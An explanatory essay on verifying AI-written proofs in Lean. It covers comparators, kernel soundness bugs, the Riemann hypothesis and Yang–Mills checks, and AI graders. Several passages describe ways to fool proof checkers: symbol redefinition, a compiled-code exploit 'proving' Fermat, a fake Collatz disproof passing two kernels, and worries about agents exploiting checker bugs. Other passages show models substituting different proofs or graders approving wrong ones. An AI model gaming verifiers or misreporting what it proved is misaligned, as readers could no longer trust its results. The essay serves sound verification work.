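Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. These groups are the building blocks of all finite collections of symmetries, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. A reader can ignore most of them, but about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

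He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. This reasoning is good but covers only half of the possible errors. If a faulty definition fitted too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and if it fitted every group, the theorem would be trivial. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule out definitions that are too broad.

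Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. It seems to Buzzard that the company published before some of the formal proofs were ready.

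Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that even when a formal statement matches the one in a paper, the formal proof may follow a different argument, so it can't establish that the paper's proof is correct.

### Does the code compile?

Lean compiles a project by building and checking every file in order. A missing file, a failed tactic or a rejected proof term produces an error. Few people have a computer that can run this test on the largest AI-written proofs. Compiling also carries a risk, because Lean is a general programming language and a file can run commands while it compiles, including commands that delete other files. Careful users therefore compile unfamiliar code in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the machine.

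Buzzard took this precaution when Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine of that size.

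The project also shows why compiling all the pieces separately isn't enough. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University that stores a graph of theorem statements and records which ones each proof relies on. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the statements it relied on, while other agents worked on proving those. The agents filled the last gap on 17 August 2026, after writing about six billion tokens.

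At that moment Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but the platform had checked each proof only against the statements that proof relied on. If theorem A's proof assumes theorem B, and theorem B's proof assumes theorem A, each proof passes this check but neither theorem has been proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that a Claude agent told the project's readers that evening not to call the theorem formalised yet. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and built them as a single project a day later.

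A successful build also holds only for particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 per cent of its proof files changed, and people or agents had to repair most of those individually. Anyone repeating a build needs to know which versions it used.

Compiling still doesn't mean that Lean has accepted a complete proof. A file in which `sorry` replaces the proof compiles too, with a warning.

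### Does the code prove that statement?

A project can state the right theorem but contain a valid proof of a different one, and a theorem's name doesn't reliably show what was proved. The Fermat project includes results named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, but they are special cases that suffice for this proof. Its documentation warns against citing them as formal versions of the general theorems.

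Lean also lets users redefine symbols. Suppose a file changed the meaning of ^ so that xⁿ was always 1. Fermat's Last Theorem would look unchanged on the screen, but it would mean only that 1 + 1 is not equal to 1, and Lean would accept a proof at once.

A program called a comparator catches such tricks. Somebody the reader trusts writes a short "challenge" file, which states the theorem, puts `sorry` in place of the proof and imports only vetted libraries. The AI system's project is the "solution". According to Lean's documentation, the user also lists the axioms that the solution may use. The comparator extracts the raw contents of the challenge and the solution and tests whether the two theorem statements are identical, including every definition behind them. It would detect the altered ^ as a different definition, even if it looked the same on screen. The comparator then rechecks the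 whole proof with the kernel.

For the Fermat proof, the challenge file imported only Mathlib, and the comparator confirmed that the statements matched. The final statement therefore uses none of the thousands of definitions Claude wrote along the way, many of which were narrower than the usual ones. A poor definition could have made the proof harder to find, but it couldn't have changed what the proof established. Similarly, a false intermediate statement could only have wasted effort, because the kernel wouldn't have accepted a proof of it. Other agents caught several false statements before anyone spent time trying to prove them. On the last day, a false lemma passed one agent's review before another agent found a counterexample.

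The list of axioms can expose a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* gives an example. The security company found a bug in the fast compiled code that Lean can use for calculations. For one unusual input, this code and Lean's ordinary definitions gave different answers. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

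The kernel had correctly checked a valid deduction from a false assumption, which was that the compiled code's answer could be trusted. Anyone who asked for the list of assumptions could see this one alongside the standard three. `sorry` shows up in the same list, so a reader doesn't have to search millions of lines for it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and a second within five days.

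### Is the proof valid?

The kernel can also be wrong. A soundness bug is a mistake in a proof checker that lets it accept a false statement, and a single one can be used to "prove" anything. In 2026, people using AI found several in Lean's kernel. On 22 July the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and the bug didn't affect the recommended check with the comparator.

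Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`. So did nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, Rust.

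The disproof was false, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how it passed both checks. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of a complicated kind of definition. nanoda did inspect that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the invalid expression that the disproof put there. nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, but the version that passed the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

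Nobody is likely to trigger this bug by accident. Lean's ordinary input route catches the faulty definition, so an attacker has to write a program that sends it directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the idea of forbidding such programs, because an attacker could get around the ban by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

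Lawrence Paulson, a creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also pointed out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Two days later, de Moura had some evidence in favour of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. Selsam was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people actually publish, but the results do show that a second kernel makes an attack harder.

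A second kernel needs a different design from the first. The lean4lean kernel shared the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the official design. The Lean Kernel Arena archive now lists 36 checkers, but two with nothing in common would add more protection than ten that shared a design.

Some people worried that AI agents would start looking for such bugs whenever a proof was too hard. This would be a serious problem, since the agents are good at finding them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He would probably hear of a case, but an exploit that worked perfectly might go unnoticed.

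He therefore looked for a remedy that doesn't depend on the agents' good behaviour. The result was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows how to interpret everything con-leche accepts as a true statement about sets, so if con-leche ever accepted a contradiction, set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, would also contain one. The proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

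The soundness proof for con-leche rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure, which is where the official kernel had the Collatz bug. Other risks remain. The official kernel checked the soundness proof, so the argument is partly circular, though this would matter only if the proof depended on an undiscovered bug in that kernel. The compiler used to build con-leche could also be faulty. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. The two programs are built with unrelated compilers, so a fault in one compiler could not by itself make both accept a false proof.

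*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has included the additional proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron since version 4.35.0, and that a user can run them all with one command. The extra safety takes little time. con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

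### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had their most important test so far a month later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has a four-page paper and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Nobody yet understood the argument, so at first mathematicians had only the Lean code to rely on.

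The first of Buzzard's questions was the easiest to answer, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the claim that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is 0 at all of them. The function is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the definition excludes that point. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition before the proof existed.

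Mathlib already defined the zeta function, so volunteers could write a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, without reading any of the new code. Most AI-written proofs don't start with this advantage. If Mathlib had lacked the definition, Alpöge or Claude would have had to write it, and a reader would have had to find it among 17 million lines and confirm that it was the right one. The same people or systems would then have written both the proof and the definition that others used to judge it.

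Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first to compile the project, Quanta Magazine reported. He finished before noon in New York on the day of the announcement. The results he had posted by about five that afternoon are in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Finished within two hours of the compilation |
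| nanoda, whole proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche (newest version), whole proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| Official kernel, whole proof | Still running | Can use only one thread |
| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean | No verdict | Couldn't process one type used in the proof |

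The last row is not a rejection. The shipped versions were older and didn't support that kind of type, and the newer con-leche did.

Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. A comparison tool built into con-leche showed that the theorems match the challenge file. He also checked whether the compiled Mathlib files on his machine were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, because someone could otherwise have altered the definition of the zeta function inside the library, where a reader of the new code would never have looked.

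Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped to test its own proof. Readers don't have to take the agent's word for the results, because Sutherland published the raw proof, the challenge file and the commands. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on them, which takes less than four minutes on a large machine. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started again from Alpöge's original files and reached the same result on 21 November (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

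On the same day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. It had taken about a day to establish that the Riemann Hypothesis was true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions and answers yes to each. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof, and con-ron had also accepted it. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Malicious code in the source files couldn't have interfered with the kernels, because they had worked on the raw proof, which contains no commands for a computer to run.

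The proof has since become much shorter. Volunteers first tried to delete code that the main theorems didn't use. This could remove only about 8 per cent, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original number, and an edition for human readers has about 300,000. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory.

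The formal statements haven't changed, so the rewrite doesn't prove anything new, but far more people can now repeat the checks. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through the comparator with six kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and two builds of the official kernel. All six accepted it, and the run took five hours.

Few projects of this size have had so much attention. De Moura mentions another Lean proof with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current way of running external kernels won't work at that scale. His team is working on more compact files and on kernels that recheck only what has changed.

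## How are proofs judged when no matching formal proof exists?

Roughly 400 of the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with no Lean code. Other AI-written papers come with code that proves less than the paper claims, or proves the paper's theorem by a different argument. Readers have to judge for themselves whatever Lean's kernel didn't check.

| What comes with the paper | What Lean settles | What people still have to judge |
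|---|---|---|
| No formal proof | Nothing | The whole argument |
| A formal proof of a weaker statement | The weaker statement | Everything the paper claims beyond it |
| A formal proof of the right theorem by a different argument | The theorem | The paper's own argument and its lemmas |

### Papers with no formal proof

OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026). The reason was a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

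A single wrong sign can invalidate a long proof. Suppose an argument needs two large quantities to nearly cancel, as in 1,000 − 998 = 2. If the minus should have been a plus, the result is 1,998, and every later step that relied on a small result fails. A tired reader can easily miss this error on page 40, but in a formal proof the kernel would reject the step.

The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. If three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn at random, there would have been about a 17 per cent chance that none of the three had Lean code. A single sign error apparently accounted for all three withdrawals, so they are closer to one event than to three. The 17 papers withdrawn or repaired are 2.4 per cent of the release, but the share with errors is probably higher, because few of the 722 can have been read carefully in four days.

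Human authors can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI for small pieces of a proof they already understand. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper in mathematical physics, includes seven technical lemmas and propositions that its authors proved with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They generated these one at a time and reviewed each carefully before adding it. They knew what each lemma had to establish and how they would use it, whereas a referee of an entirely AI-written paper has to work out both.

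### A formal proof that was too weak

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It has been very successful, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The Millennium Prize problem, as Jaffe and Witten officially describe it in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, is to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, but not that it has a mass gap.

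OpenAI took the proof to a group of physicists who said they had neither expected nor asked for it. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the chair was David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong force. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the prize problem's description. Douglas also knew Lean. In July, he had used it in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) to set out an argument that physicists trust but can't yet prove rigorously.

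A computer could check every step of the formal proof, so the committee didn't have to. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and theorem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the informal one. They planned to release the Lean code first. The 1,147-page written proof would be released later, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

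On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. As a simpler example, suppose someone proves that a quantum theory with certain general properties exists. The proof could be valid but about the wrong theory, because a theory whose particles never affect one another has many of the properties that physicists require of any quantum theory.

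The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the construction was better than OpenAI's announced theorem claimed. The committee's five members accepted the existence proof but found that it didn't properly credit earlier work.

Their review took several weeks, whereas checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day, mainly because Mathlib already contained the statement. For Yang–Mills theory, someone first had to decide how to state the problem correctly, and few people are qualified to do that.

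Mathematicians objected that they couldn't see the proof during the review. The committee released the Lean code on 10 November, with a part still missing, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. Gross's group defended a short, fixed delay because it allows a proof to appear with an account of what it establishes. The weak theorem supports their case, since outsiders could have compiled the code and wrongly concluded that it settled the matter. But a delay also stops other experts from finding such a weakness. The committee accepted that a group shouldn't set the rules it applies, and on 25 November it released all its remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

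### The right theorem by a different argument

When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explained that anyone could check the mathematics without taking the company's word for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they object that a reader who wants to learn the written paper's method or reuse one of its lemmas can't assume that Lean has checked either.

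To formalise a proof, an AI system usually starts with a correct formal statement and a prose proof, then revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the statement, but not whether it follows the prose, so the formal proof may not match the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example. Let

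p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. A deliberately bad proof relies on the false claims that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative for x ≥ −1 because (x − 1)² is a square and x + 1 is nonnegative.

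When asked to write the bad proof's argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Somebody who heard only that "the proof was checked in Lean" might conclude that the bad proof was sound. In another test, the model was given a correct proof about symmetric matrices and returned a different correct proof that skipped the original's change of coordinates.

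The Navier–Stokes paper has a more technical mismatch. Its Lemma 8.6 concerns a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma looks for a function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. It bounds the size of this new function and its derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give, in effect:

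- **Paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the new function, the paper's bound needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker.

The difference comes from how the two proofs sum an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. Each derivative of F that a proof can use divides its bound on the wave at frequency k by another factor of 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives of the answer uses up m of these factors, and recovering N⁻¹F from F uses up one more. With m + 4 derivatives, three factors are left, so the proof must sum 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all frequencies. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof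 uses a series with a fourth power, so it needs one more derivative.

This calculation supports the paper's bound, so the mismatch probably doesn't come from an error. The weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem, but a mathematician who needs the version with four derivatives has to rely on the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues found another mismatch in an estimate involving pressure, where the written and Lean proofs use different methods and reach bounds that are hard to compare. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

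### How hard is a faithful translation?

To check the prose as well, a system would have to translate every definition, lemma and argument without changing its meaning. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this perfectly for every text. Their example is a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in some fixed number of variables, at least ten. For polynomial number e in the list, written pₑ, the textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

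pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists, and sometimes it doesn't. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 give a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without one. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean won't enforce this, because its usual way of writing "the smallest number such that" returns 0 if no such number exists. The code then takes r to be 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

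The theorem is that no program can always determine whether nₑ exists, even with an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. The proof uses a known result that lets one turn any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. The number nₑ then exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. One could use the device to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there were one, but if the program stops on every input, the testing never ends. The full proof shows that no method avoids this difficulty, and that more elaborate definitions produce even harder problems.

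The theorem assumes a translator that must handle every text in an infinite family without ever making a mistake or answering "I don't know". A practical translator could leave a doubtful passage untranslated, or add the condition "if nₑ exists". It could also ask the author to prove that nₑ exists, as a good referee would. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator, but we can't infer from it how often a real one would mistranslate an ordinary paper.

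In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the result. Meta had reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI systems.

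Another option is to have an AI write a new prose proof from the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues reply that somebody would still have to check that translation and compare it with the original. If the new proof replaces the original, the comparison is unnecessary, but people would still have to check that the new prose matches the code. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that HumanLean flags mismatches in AI proofs, and that a test on nine papers found no errors. Nine papers are too few to be reassuring, because even if a quarter of all such papers had errors, a random sample of nine would contain none about 8 per cent of the time.

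### Can AI grade proofs in prose?

For most of the 400 October papers without Lean code, the quickest way to check a proof is with another AI model. One of the clearest measurements of how reliable such checks are comes from Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems. Of the 200 AI-approved solutions that mathematicians could clearly judge, only 63 (about 32 per cent) were correct.

The same run gives a rough estimate of how often Aletheia's verifier approved a wrong proof. If the 12 approved solutions without a clear verdict were right as often as the rest, the verifier approved about 67 right solutions and 145 wrong ones. If Aletheia also had no correct solution to any of the other 488 problems, it failed to solve about 633 problems, and the verifier approved a wrong solution to 145 of them, or 23 per cent. Aletheia could revise a solution until the verifier approved it, so this isn't the error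 rate for a single reading.

The same grader's approvals would be much more reliable on easier material. If 90 per cent of the solutions to a set of exercises were right, and the grader passed all of those and 23 per cent of the wrong ones, about 97.5 per cent of its approvals would be correct. A grader's accuracy on solved contest problems is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on open problems.

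Suppose a second grader had read the 200 solutions, passed all 63 correct ones and rejected 90 per cent of the 137 wrong ones. About 82 per cent of the solutions it passed would have been correct. If it had tended to miss the same errors as the first grader and rejected only half of the wrong solutions, the figure would have been 48 per cent.

Models have improved since then, but graders still make large mistakes. For example, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gave high marks to two of its own failed proofs.

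AI is more useful for finding particular faults than for confirming that there are none. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, and in under three and a half minutes it pointed out that the paper had four derivatives and the code had five. A person could check this by looking up both passages. If the model had found nothing, a person would have had to read everything to confirm that.

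### Too few referees

People still have to read the proofs that neither Lean nor an AI grader can settle, and there aren't enough people to do it. If a referee needed 40 hours for each of the 400 October papers without Lean code, reading them all once would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Forty hours may be too low for the longest papers. First Proof used 30 mathematicians to referee 39 answers to problems whose solutions were already known.

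The companies that produce the papers don't have to do this work. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected the day after the October release that mathematicians hadn't asked for it, and called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. The Yang–Mills committee has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has received several other submissions about the theory and plans to recruit more experts, but it can't promise to review them all.

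Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) came out of a late-October meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. It recommends changes in how departments evaluate research and hire people, many of which it says may temporarily add to faculty workloads. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of reusable libraries. This would take time from experts who are also needed as referees. But once they have agreed on a definition and added it to a library, referees don't have to check it again for every new paper.

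## How much of a result is owed to people?

In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented ten Erdős problems as solved by GPT-5, but Thomas Bloom pointed out within days that they already had published solutions. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Seven months later, Bloom co-wrote a paper verifying a new result from another OpenAI model, a disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

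Machine checking would not have prevented the problem in October 2025, because if GPT-5 had copied a published solution into Lean, the kernel would have accepted it just as it accepts a new discovery. The kernel's check doesn't depend on who had the main idea, whether the proof was already in print, or how many other problems the system failed to solve, but we need to know these things before we call a system superhuman. A system that finds a forgotten paper has done useful work without proving anything new, and one that completes somebody's half-finished argument has done less than one that started from the problem alone.

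### Was the answer already in print?

Checking that a result is new is harder than checking that it is correct. A literature search can find an earlier proof but can't rule one out, because the earlier author may have used different terms or proved something more general without mentioning the case in question.

Benchmark designers reduce the risk by choosing their problems carefully. Epoch AI's list of open problems includes only those that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. These mathematicians usually know the literature, but Epoch AI can still say only that, to the best of its knowledge, the problems were unsolved when it released them.

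First Proof uses unpublished problems so that a system can't look up the answer. A system can still borrow from a similar published proof without credit, as some did in the second batch. *Third Batch Benchmark* (First Proof Project, 2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which about 30 referees gave without knowing which system had written each answer. Readers can now see whether a correct proof uses someone else's idea without credit.

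Training data makes novelty harder to judge. A mathematician who read a paper every day for 40 years would read about 15,000, while Epoch AI supplies models with 476,000 on one benchmark. Developers can search a model's training data for an exact copy of a solution, but they are much less likely to notice the same idea in different notation or in pieces spread over several papers. Outsiders can't even search for exact copies in the training data of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models, because the companies haven't released it.

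Mathematicians use earlier work too, so using it doesn't disqualify an AI system's result. Wiles relied on many other people's theorems to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Google DeepMind's autonomy scale grades what the people operating a system contributed, not what the system took from the literature. To compare a system fairly with human mathematicians, we would also need to know how much it added to the work available to it. That question became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026.

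### The dispute over Euler and Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's proof that a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up depends on a smooth outside force. Most experts left this force out of the equations, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that adding it might make a flow blow up.

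About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up their approach with the help of language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that an Euler flow can blow up under a smooth force. They checked the proof in Lean, but the models' written explanation was barely readable, so Buckmaster and Alpöge began to work through it and rewrite it for other mathematicians before publishing.

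| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their forced Euler result |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the model it later uses |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and starts its search |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check, and its staff speak to Buckmaster |
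| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, two minutes before midnight in New York |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of the pair's method and then concentrated on the outside force. He says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, which would acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Axios reports that Buckmaster also alleges that when he threatened to make the conversations public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

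The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model didn't look up user data, but that he got no answer about training. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

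OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair made it public. The company says it contacted them after finishing its own proof because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, and let them see its prompts. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, and that even the Euler theorems differ because OpenAI's involves no outside force. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler result.

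In the same post, OpenAI said it thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but conceded that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. De-identified data is data with names and other personal details removed. The concession was serious because removing an author's name from a draft proof leaves all the mathematics in place.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company went further the next day. It told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months, which include the breakthrough of 15 August, to have influenced the system, including through training. But the denial doesn't cover the prompts of Alpöge, who had been working with Buckmaster for about a year. Axios notes that OpenAI doesn't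 train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, so part of the answer may depend on which accounts the two men used and how they had set them.

An experiment could show whether the drafts made a difference, but it would be very expensive. Suppose the drafts had doubled the chance that a run like OpenAI's succeeds, from 30 to 60 per cent. To detect this reliably, OpenAI would need about 40 runs with a model trained on the drafts and another 40 with one trained without them. Even at $1 million a run, the lowest estimate for the original run, the 80 runs would cost $80 million. Training the second model would cost more still.

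The rumour could have helped OpenAI even if no data leaked. It suggested that AI could already solve a Millennium Prize problem, which made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on the attempt. It is less clear whether OpenAI also got the idea of using an outside force from the rumour. OpenAI says it had agents on both the forced and unforced versions, and the Euler result that led it to add more agents was unforced. A dated record of the prompts and the number of agents on each version would show whether and when the company shifted its effort towards the forced version.

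Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit whichever side is right. Their idea was public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster, who also built on their work, wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it. The agents still had to find a construction that people hadn't found, so the result is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that AI can find a new approach to a famous problem without people.

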